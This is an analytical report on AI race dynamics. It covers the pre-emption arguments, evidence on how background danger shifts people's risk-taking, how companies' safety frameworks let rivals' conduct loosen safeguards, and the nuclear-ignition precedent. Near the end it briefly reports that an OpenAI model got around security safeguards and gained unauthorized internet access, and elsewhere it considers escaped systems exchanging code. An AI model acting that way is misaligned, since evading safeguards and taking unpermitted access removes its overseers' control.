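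If a rival can steal the technology, building it first may not stop the rival, so s is low. If the rival can't steal it, the rival has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. A calculation that counts only accidents involving the two AI systems leaves out the danger of war.

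Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might still race. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. They conclude that a state concerned mainly with its own survival would build. Under the pre-emption formula, it should build only if building first has at least a 44% chance of stopping China. The example also treats the 20% chance that China will build as fixed, although an American project could raise it.

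A careful developer has the strongest case for launching first when its AI really is safer than its rival's. In Tan's example, if the developer's risk is 5% and its rival's is 9%, launching first avoids an expected loss of 40, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". That exceeds the launch cost of 10, so the developer should launch even if the AI has no commercial value. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The three companies can't all be the safest, and if each believes it is, their concern about catastrophe speeds up the race.

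A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a leader that doubles its lead can double its safety level, up to full safety. But the leader has to use the lead for safety. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, a six-month delay lowers it only to about 19%. A short lead is therefore worth much more if safety research speeds up near the end, as Bostrom expects. Stafford and colleagues warn that a large lead may push a hostile and capable laggard to gamble.

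Katzke and Futerman's proposal is more convincing for the few states that could verify an agreement than for a single lab with many competitors. They expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need large, visible facilities and be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That expectation may have been more plausible in 2024 than now, when companies sell their most capable systems to the public. Still, the fact that a lab can't stop the others doesn't by itself justify building, because s may be just as low if it builds.

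A leader can also use its lead to bargain with a rival. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Suppose such a pact has a 50% chance of stopping a rival whose AI carries a 9% risk. If the leader also holds back, the total risk falls to 4.5%. If the leader instead builds its own system with a 5% risk, and has the same 50% chance of stopping the rival, the total risk rises slightly, to 9.3%.

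## Do people take fewer risks when other dangers surround them?

The theorems on background risk start from a given utility curve. They don't establish which curve real people have, or whether people follow expected utility theory at all. Economists have looked for evidence in laboratories, in household surveys and in places just after an earthquake or a war. The laboratory and survey results mostly point to more caution, though the effect is often small. Some of the disaster studies find that people became more cautious, while others find that they took more risks.

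### Adding a second risk to an experiment

In a laboratory experiment published in 2015 by the economists Mickael Beaud and Marc Willinger, each subject divided a sum of money between a safe asset and a risky one in two otherwise identical situations, one with a fair background risk and one without. The stakes were high for an experiment, and most subjects behaved as risk vulnerability predicts.

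Lusk and Coble (2008), in *Risk aversion in the presence of background risk*, found a less consistent effect. Their subjects chose among a series of lotteries, with or without an independent background risk that had an average payoff of either zero or less than zero. Subjects showed some sign of greater risk aversion when the background risk was present, but this result, like the theory, depended on how people are assumed to combine background gains and losses with the lottery prizes.

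In *The effect of additional background risk on mixed risk behavior*, Mussio and de Oliveira (2022) tested 272 American adults online. Each person made 16 choices about how to combine sums of money and fair bets. They then learned that they also faced a 50% chance of losing 50 of their 100 starting experimental dollars, and made the same choices again in a different order.

| Share of participants | Before the added risk | After |
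|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 36.5% | 42.0% |
| Risk neutral | 21.9% | 16.1% |
| Risk loving | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| Temperate | 36.1% | 38.6% |

The risk-averse share rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the risk-neutral share fell by about as much. The change in temperance was too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures are weak evidence. The stakes were small, since 50 experimental dollars were worth about 63 cents. Mussio and de Oliveira counted people as risk averse if they made at least four cautious choices out of six, a standard that someone choosing at random would meet 34% of the time. The share who met it before the risk was added was only slightly higher, at 36.5%, so many answers may have been noise. The added risk also lost people 25 experimental dollars on average, so some may have reacted to being poorer rather than to the uncertainty. The added risk always came in the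 second set of choices, so practice could also explain part of the change.

In a 2007 field experiment at a coin show, Glenn Harrison, John List and Charles Towe offered coin collectors and dealers lotteries whose prizes were cash, professionally graded coins, or ungraded coins whose quality the subjects had to judge for themselves. People were moderately risk averse when the prizes were cash or graded coins, and much more so when the coins were ungraded. Harrison and colleagues treat the uncertainty about quality as a background risk and conclude that the result fits expected utility theory.

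The blog Healthcare Economist offers another explanation. Buyers may suspect that a seller who leaves a valuable coin ungraded has something to hide. Subjects who thought this way would avoid the lottery with the most valuable coin because they expected a worse coin, so they would look risk averse even if they weren't. The uncertainty in the experiment was also about the prizes themselves, whereas a recession affects a household whichever shares it buys.

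### Do people keep two risks apart?

Other experiments test temperance directly. In one of Mussio and de Oliveira's tasks, a person starts with 55 experimental dollars and chooses whether to keep two fair risks apart or combine them. One risk is plus or minus 5 and the other is plus or minus 45. A person who keeps them apart faces only one of the two, and has an equal chance of ending with 10, 50, 60 or 100. A person who combines them has an even chance of facing neither risk and keeping the 55, and otherwise faces both, with an equal chance of ending with 5, 15, 95 or 105. A temperate person keeps the risks apart.

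Deck and Schlesinger found in *Exploring Higher-Order Risk Effects* (2008, published in a journal in 2010) that most people did the opposite. Charles Noussair, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen then gave choices of the same general form to a representative sample of Dutch adults and to a group of students. They report in *Higher order risk attitudes, demographics, and financial decisions* that most decisions in both groups were temperate. Because this was true of the students too, the broader sample alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

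Presentation may explain part of it. *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* describes experiments in which some people saw each lottery as a single list of final amounts and probabilities, instead of as one coin flip followed by another. The possible outcomes were the same, but people who saw the list made fewer temperate choices and showed no general preference for temperance. Temperance is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a board would act after its staff had set out the scenarios in a table.

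Temperance seems to matter outside the laboratory. Noussair and colleagues found that it predicted how risky people's investments were, while ordinary risk aversion was unrelated to their financial decisions. Schneider and Sutter suggest in *Risk preferences and field behavior* (2026) that studies often find little connection between measured risk aversion and real behavior partly because they leave out prudence and temperance. But as the exponential utility curve showed, temperance alone doesn't make people more careful when they face a background risk, so these results support only part of the case for caution.

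### Households in uncertain times

Surveys can cover larger sums and more realistic dangers than laboratory experiments, but without the same control. Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella used a Bank of Italy survey that asked people how much they would pay for a hypothetical security with an even chance of gaining 10 million lire (about 5,000 euros) or losing the purchase price. They measured background risk by how much output per person had fluctuated in each respondent's province. In their 2008 paper, people in less stable provinces were more risk averse. Those provinces may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of jobs they offer.

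Following the same people over time removes some of these differences. Between 2004 and 2012, the German Socio-Economic Panel repeatedly asked almost 12,000 heads of household how willing they were to take risks. They were less willing after months in which the German stock market had been more volatile. In 2004 and 2009, the panel also asked how much of an imaginary 100,000-euro prize they would stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling the stake or losing half of it. If we assume exponential utility and count money in units of 100,000 euros, the answers imply that r, the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, rises by about 1.15 when volatility doubles. Someone who would have staked about 46,000 euros would stake about 21,500 if volatility doubled.

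That is a large effect, and it concerns an existing danger getting worse, which is where the theory's prediction is weakest. But it is based on only two survey years, and much else changed between 2004 and the worst of the financial crisis.

The crisis also made clients of an Italian bank more risk averse. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) found that the increase was unrelated to changes in the clients' wealth or background risk, and suggest that the cause may be psychological. In a later version, they report that students became more risk averse after watching a scene from a horror film, though it had no effect on their finances. Akbari et al. (2023) suggest that financial stress may act as a background uncertainty and lead people to pass up profitable investments. If so, it may be hard for any survey to separate the effects of mood and calculation.

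### A danger to life

In *Financial Risk-Taking under Health Risk*, Bos, Drupp and colleagues (2023) studied COVID-19 as a background risk to health. They ran an investment experiment with more than 5,000 Germans in five rounds during 2020 and 2021. In each round, participants received one euro and chose how much to put into a lottery with an equal chance of multiplying the stake by 2.5 or losing it. The lottery's odds stayed the same throughout, while infections rose and fell at different times in different counties.

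Before vaccines were available, people invested less when infections in their county were higher. Bos and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of infections reduced investment by 0.22 percentage points. They call this effect modest, but note that infections rose almost twentyfold between their August and December 2020 rounds.

Lost wages don't seem to explain the result. The effect was strong in counties where many people could work from home, and so were better protected against losing income, and too small to detect where few people could. Fear may explain it better. People reported more fear when local infections rose, and Bos and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in fear caused by infections lowered investment by almost 0.3%. That estimate assumes that infections affect investment only through fear, which is doubtful because they also threaten people's health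 and jobs.

Once vaccines were available, higher local infections no longer raised people's fear or lowered their investments. Bos and colleagues conclude that a background risk can stop affecting people's other choices when they have a way to limit its harm. But average investment was still lower in the winter of 2021 than that summer, so something besides local infections also affected it.

The risk of infection can only make a person worse off, so it is not a fair risk. In Bos and colleagues' model, a higher chance of infection makes people invest less only if being ill would make them more averse to financial risk than being well. The simple theory of wealth doesn't need this condition about how health and money interact.

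Dangers to income can have a small total effect even when people are sensitive to them. Bos and colleagues cite work by Andreas Fagereng and others on wage risk that workers can't insure against. Each unit of this risk strongly affected how people invested, but the risk was small, so it changed their portfolios little.

### After a disaster or a war

People who have lived through a disaster have usually suffered a loss as well as learned about a danger, and the two can have opposite effects on how much risk they take.

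Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah offered people in rural Indonesia gambles for real money. Those who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake chose safer gambles. They also thought another disaster was more likely, and Cameron and Shah conclude that this belief made them more cautious, beyond the effect of any lost income. Of all the disaster studies, this one comes closest to a test of risk vulnerability, because everyone was offered the same gambles but people differed in how dangerous they thought their surroundings were.

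Chie Hanaoka, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe found that men in parts of Japan where the great earthquake of 2011 was more intense became more willing to take risks. They used a national survey that had questioned the same people before and after the earthquake. The change was almost as large five years later, and these men also gambled more. Women showed no such pattern.

Catherine Eckel, Mahmoud El-Gamal and Rick Wilson tested people shortly after they had fled Hurricane Katrina in 2005. For comparison, they also tested evacuees a year later and similar residents of Houston. The people tested shortly after the evacuation tended to make risky choices, and the usual personal characteristics could not explain this tendency.

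Studies of war have mixed results too. Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people in Burundi exposed to more violence during the civil war took more risks in experiments. In Afghanistan, Michael Callen and colleagues asked some people to recall a frightening experience before choosing between gambles. Among people who had been exposed to violence, recalling one strengthened a preference for certainty.

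Lost wealth probably explains part of the disagreement. On most utility curves that economists use, a poorer person is more cautious. But people who have not accepted the loss may gamble to get it back, as prospect theory predicts. People may also take risks when they can't meet their basic needs, much as the person with a kinked utility curve did. Monthly surveys of 472 adults in France and the UK over a year fit this pattern. People just above the level of resources they needed avoided risks, and people below it took more.

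Emotions also matter. Temporary ones might explain evacuees' choices in the weeks after a hurricane, but not a change in Japanese men that lasted five years.

People's beliefs about danger could lead them to take more risks or fewer. A villager who has seen one flood may expect another, while someone who has survived a war may think the worst is over.

Cautious people may also leave a violent district, which would make those who remain look bold even though nobody has changed. This is hard to rule out when comparing districts after a war. The Japanese survey is less vulnerable to this because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, so its finding of greater boldness is hard to dismiss.

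The Indonesian result on beliefs and the German result on infections are the closest comparisons for a company or government that fears a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A country that has just lost a war or suffered an attack may behave more like the Japanese men.

### Saving in the shadow of nuclear war

All of these people expected a future. The economist Joel Slemrod studied what people do when they doubt there will be one. Saving means giving up something now for something later, so it is worth less to anyone who thinks a nuclear war may come first.

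Suppose someone with log utility divides 100 between the present and a later period, and savings earn no interest. If they are certain to survive to the later period, they save 50. With an 80% chance of survival they save about 44, and with a 50% chance they save about 33.

In 1986 Slemrod compared private saving in the United States with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved less when the clock stood closer to midnight. Slemrod later found that saving was lower in countries where more people expected a world war, and he and the political scientist Bruce Russett found a similar connection in individual Americans' answers.

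The clock's hands seldom move, and saving also depends on taxes, inflation and the age of the population, so the first result could easily be a coincidence. The later studies make that less likely, though people who expect war may also differ from others in ways that affect their saving.

Research in Malawi by Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler, which Bos and colleagues cite, supports the same mechanism. The reason the danger changed is clearer in this case, because AIDS treatment had arrived. Where it became available, even people without HIV reported saving more and investing more in their children's education, because they now thought they were less likely to die.

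These findings suggest that people act as if a shorter future were worth less. They don't show whether fear of nuclear war makes people take more risks, because saving less is not the same as gambling. An actor who thinks this way has a reason to accept more AI risk for benefits that arrive soon, but only if the danger will persist, and people who save less during a crisis may not have considered how long it will last.

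### From small bets to boards and cabinets

The sums in these experiments are so small that the usual theory has trouble explaining any caution. The German lottery returned an average of 1.25 euros per euro invested. Someone with log utility would put a sixth of their total wealth in it, so they would invest the whole euro if they owned more than six. Someone with ten times as much relative risk aversion would invest the whole euro if they owned more than about 61. Yet on average people kept some of the money, and they kept more when infections were high.

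They therefore did not weigh the lottery together with everything else they owned, which the theorems assume people do. Mu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people who refuse small, favorable bets. The theorems can't explain why fear of infection changed how people felt about one euro.

This makes the experiments better evidence about emotion than about calculation. Emotion can affect professionals too. In an experiment published in 2015, Alain Cohn and colleagues had finance professionals think about either a market boom or a crash before investing. Those who thought about a crash were more fearful and invested less, although the investment was the same. They were affected despite their experience with risk, and there is no obvious reason why a chief executive or a minister would be different.

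Unlike the participants in these studies, boards and cabinets meet more than once, ask for advice and argue before they decide. Most of what they put at risk belongs to other people, and an executive with limited liability or a leader who expects to lose office may have personal reasons to gamble. Boards and cabinets can also act on the danger itself, while participants could only get vaccinated or stay at home. The experiments can show that a sense of danger changes choices for reasons unrelated to the gamble, but not how large the change would be in a decision that puts billions of dollars or many lives at stake.

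The effect of talk about an AI race is especially hard to study. A researcher could randomly assign some participants to read that a rival country is close to building superintelligence, then ask all participants how large a chance of AI catastrophe they would accept. But readers might conclude that holding back is dangerous, that the rival's victory would be a disaster, or that nobody can control AI any longer. The first two beliefs would tend to raise the risk people accept and the third would tend to lower it, so large effects in opposite directions might offset each other in the average answer.

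Many people may also see AI as the greater danger. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports estimates from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In July 2023, its users thought that if a global catastrophe occurred, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause, compared with 33% for nuclear war and 27% for biotechnology. In a separate survey, college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. Someone with such beliefs who reads about a race may conclude mainly that the danger from AI is growing. These old estimates show how people rank the dangers, but not how much of one danger they would accept to escape another.

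None of these experiments and surveys studied AI developers or government officials making choices for a company or country. The participants also knew which choice was safe, while those decision makers do not. A German who feared infection could keep the euro, and a frightened Afghan could take the certain payment. A cabinet that fears a rival's AI may see holding back as the gamble and building as the safe choice. The same fear that leads a person to refuse a lottery could then lead a government to cut its safety tests.

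## How do AI companies let rivals' risks change their own safety rules?

Some AI companies have decided in advance how a careless rival could change their own precautions. They explain this in their safety frameworks, which are mostly voluntary documents that list the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them judge a model's danger partly by comparing the model with competitors' models, or imply that they might. The study comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London.

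### Compared with what?

A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the amount it adds compared with some baseline. Companies have good reasons to consider marginal risk. Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data for a reliable estimate of absolute risk, but a comparison may still be possible. Marginal risk also distinguishes a model that only repeats what any library holds from a more worrying one that supplies a missing step.

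The result depends heavily on the baseline. In this made-up example, releasing a new model leaves the world with a 3% chance of a major biological attack over some period.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
| The models available in 2023 | 1.1% | 1.9 points |
| The company's previous model | 1.8% | 1.2 points |
| A competitor's model already on sale | 2.9% | 0.1 points |

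The model is the same in every row, but it looks 20 times as dangerous when compared with a world without AI as when compared with the competitor's product. Once the competitor has released its model, the company can treat most of the danger as background risk. A release that looked unacceptable a month earlier may then look harmless, even though the model is no safer.

Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but rarely in this way. Under a principle used in European transport, a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if many others already study it. But those laboratories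 work under strict outside supervision.

The comparison makes most sense for protection against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, guarding a company's own model from thieves adds little safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to apply this reasoning to security measures when the comparison is with such a model. It is less clear whether the code also applies it to safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

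### What five companies wrote

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no rule about competitors. The version of April 2025 covers the case where another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened,
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
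- announces the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to show it.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both followed it, neither could adopt weaker safeguards than the other. But a third developer with weaker safeguards would lower the limit for both.

Google DeepMind added a similar idea in February 2025, when it wrote that whether it adopted safety measures might depend on whether others did. It removed that sentence in September 2025. The newer text still allows weaker security for a model if less secure public models are at least as capable, and it describes some measures as having limited value unless the whole industry adopts them.

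Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, if two companies' models could each make the same attack possible, neither would be critical, because the attack could happen without either one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

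Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including downloadable models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. A company that judges its models this way may never have to announce that it has lowered its safeguards, because the model never reaches the level that requires them.

All five descriptions date from October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

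### From emergency exception to general rule

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2023 text allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

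In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It might now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because its own models would then add little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's 2023 exception required a reason to think that its AI would reduce the danger from the rival, but after 2024 the company needed only to think that its AI would add little to that danger. The later argument does not depend on stopping the rival, so the chance of doing so could be zero in the pre-emption formula.

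Anthropic restructured its safety policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It also says its earlier policy aimed to make its own models acceptably safe in absolute terms, regardless of other developers. That description omits the exception for competitors, which had been in the policy since 2024.

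Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets out both what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry recommendations. The difference is much larger for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The policy recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that even a user backed by a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logging all critical development activity and testing its models' behavior, but the company does not promise that this work will be enough.

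One threshold in the policy still has a baseline that competitors' releases can't change. To decide whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

The policy also sets rules for arguments based on marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high absolute risk, and partly relies on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it. These rules make the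 reasoning easier to check, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three commitments that depend on competitors. A model is "highly capable" here if it has crossed the threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
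| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, available at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to wait when it is well ahead or when all its close competitors are careful. It does not promise to wait when a close competitor is careless, which is the case that worries people most. The promise to wait when all close competitors are careful requires strong evidence about each of them, so it does not apply if even one is secretive.

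This also changes what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 exception, it had to keep its safeguards unless it had a reason to think a rival's were weaker. Under Appendix A, its promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it is free to continue. The company acknowledges that it will often lack this information. In April 2026 it added that it may pause in other circumstances too, and it states that it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer, but it would decide at the time, using its own judgment.

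### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem, meaning that developers acting alone can't achieve what they could achieve together. If one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances. The one that paused will also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems and its influence on the other developers.

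This argument can be sound even if the careful developer's own models are dangerous. Suppose it has four rivals, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it pauses, the total risk is 18.5%. If it continues, it adds a 2% risk of its own, but its research lowers each rival's risk to 4%, and the total falls to 16.8%. With only one rival, continuing would raise the total from 5% to 5.9%, because the research would make only one other company safer.

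Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly claims that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. The claim depends on how much safer its example makes other companies, which nobody has measured. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the trade-off is a good one, arguing that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, and that a company can still influence others from second place, though less strongly.

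Even if continuing is right, that doesn't justify weaker safeguards. In the example with four rivals, if the careful developer continues but relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is also 5%, the total risk is 19.3%, which is higher than if it had paused. A company that cites the value of its presence at the frontier should therefore be most reluctant to give up the precautions that make its presence valuable. It can reply that it would relax them only if it could not otherwise keep up, but then it has to show that the research it could still do is worth more than the protection it gave up.

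### When does matching a rival add no risk?

Anthropic's 2024 exception and OpenAI's 2025 framework both assume that a company can sometimes lower its safeguards without adding much to the total risk. To know this, the company must establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. If the company were 80% sure of each point, and the three were independent, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%.

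Williams and colleagues explain why each point is hard to establish. Companies struggle to measure even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a rival's model, and the rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show in a model's behavior. Competitive pressure tempts companies to assume that a rival's model is powerful and poorly protected, since both assumptions permit them to weaken their own safeguards. Uncertainty about a rival could therefore lead a company to remove protections, whereas Anthropic added them when it was uncertain about Opus 4.

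Whether relaxing safeguards adds risk also depends on the type of harm. Strengthening one model does nothing to stop a terrorist group that knows every model on the market and can switch freely to an unprotected one. But some people will not know which model is easiest to misuse, or will stay with the one they already have. Imagine 100 attempts at misuse, 60 by people who would use only the company's well-known model and 40 by people who would find a rival's unprotected one. If 10% of attempts succeed with an unprotected model and 1% with a protected one, an average of 4.6 attempts would succeed while the company keeps its safeguards. If it lowers them to match its rival's, the average rises to 10.

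People could also combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than they could with either one.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a product. Suppose a company's chatbot has 100 million users and causes serious psychological harm to one in every million, while a rival's has 10 million users and harms five in every million. Together they harm 150 people. If the company adopted its rival's standards, the total would rise to 550. The company's rate of harm would be no higher than its rival's, but all 400 additional victims would be its own users.

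For loss of control over AI, the argument is weaker still. Williams and colleagues point out that if one poorly protected model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double that chance. Several escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. The company could match its rival without adding risk if the two models' dangers overlapped completely, but it would need evidence that they do.

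### How small increases accumulate

A company that judges each step only against the previous one can end up accepting much more risk than it did at first. If a series of decisions each raises the risk by 10%, ten of them turn a risk of 1% into about 2.6%, and 20 turn it into 6.7%. Each increase looks small, and different companies may make the decisions, so the total increase can go unnoticed. Measuring every step against the original 1% would reveal it, which is an advantage of a fixed baseline such as Anthropic's comparison with 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that using marginal risk can lead to this kind of "risk creep".

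Standards can also fall suddenly. Suppose six companies each run a 1% risk of losing control of their AI, and a newcomer runs a 5% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is about 10.6%. If the six then lower their safeguards to the newcomer's level, that chance rises to about 30%. Each of the six could still truthfully claim to be no more dangerous than a competitor already on the market.

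A court might not accept that defense. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. The same reasoning would count against Meta's test, under which a model is critical only if the harm could not occur without it. A company that recognized a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

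### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic changed the commitments in its safety policy because it expected rivals to be careless, before it had faced that problem. In the current text, it describes a careful developer that pauses while careless ones continue, and notes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The most important threshold in the policy concerns AI-accelerated research. Anthropic counts it as reached if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year by the company's measure, it would have to see or expect about an 81-fold improvement in a year, which equals two normal years of progress. Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define, and revised it in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a steady overall pace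 does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause, because the promises to delay in Appendix A also depend on evidence about competitors. The promise for a company with a clear lead probably does not apply. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

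Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In the passage quoted there, Amodei himself describes a delay in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is a stronger step than pausing release alone, which would still let a company train new models and use them internally.

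Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed the model to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He did not give rivals' behavior as a reason, and mentioned competitors only to show that a six-week delay was a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

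OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the delay to an internal failure in which a model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. Each accepted that loss when it delayed training to deal with risks from its own models.

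If the risk falls by a tenth each year, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay would lower a 20% risk only to about 19.8%, though concentrated work on security might lower it further. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false pause.

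Competitors still affect how much more cautious Anthropic will be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October filing as saying that, apart from giving outside evaluators access, it will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. The shorter wait is partly an experiment, but it also suggests that the company will be less cautious while its rivals remain free to continue.

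## How do governments use foreign threats to justify technological gambles?

AI companies mostly point to each other as the reason they can't slow down, and governments point to other countries. Nobody can yet check how dangerous a foreign AI program would have been, but historians have been able to check two earlier threats, a German atomic bomb and a Soviet lead in missiles.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

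Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe soon feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped direct the American bomb program, wrote that the Germans might be as much as a year ahead and that a three-month delay might be fatal.

That summer the physicist Edward Teller raised a different danger at a meeting in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer. The heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

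Such a fire could spread only if the fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest version of the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first nuclear test. They assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than it probably does, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest above 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then planned could get that hot. They also admitted that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and recommended further work.

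Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this story in 1976, saying that the physicists had found ignition to be impossible and had never calculated a probability.

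Bethe is probably right about the physics, but the decision also depended on the chance that the calculation was wrong. Suppose that one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and that one in 100 of those mistakes hides a real catastrophe. The risk is then ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Weapon designers did make a serious mistake in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb released about 15 megatons, two and a half times the expected yield, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

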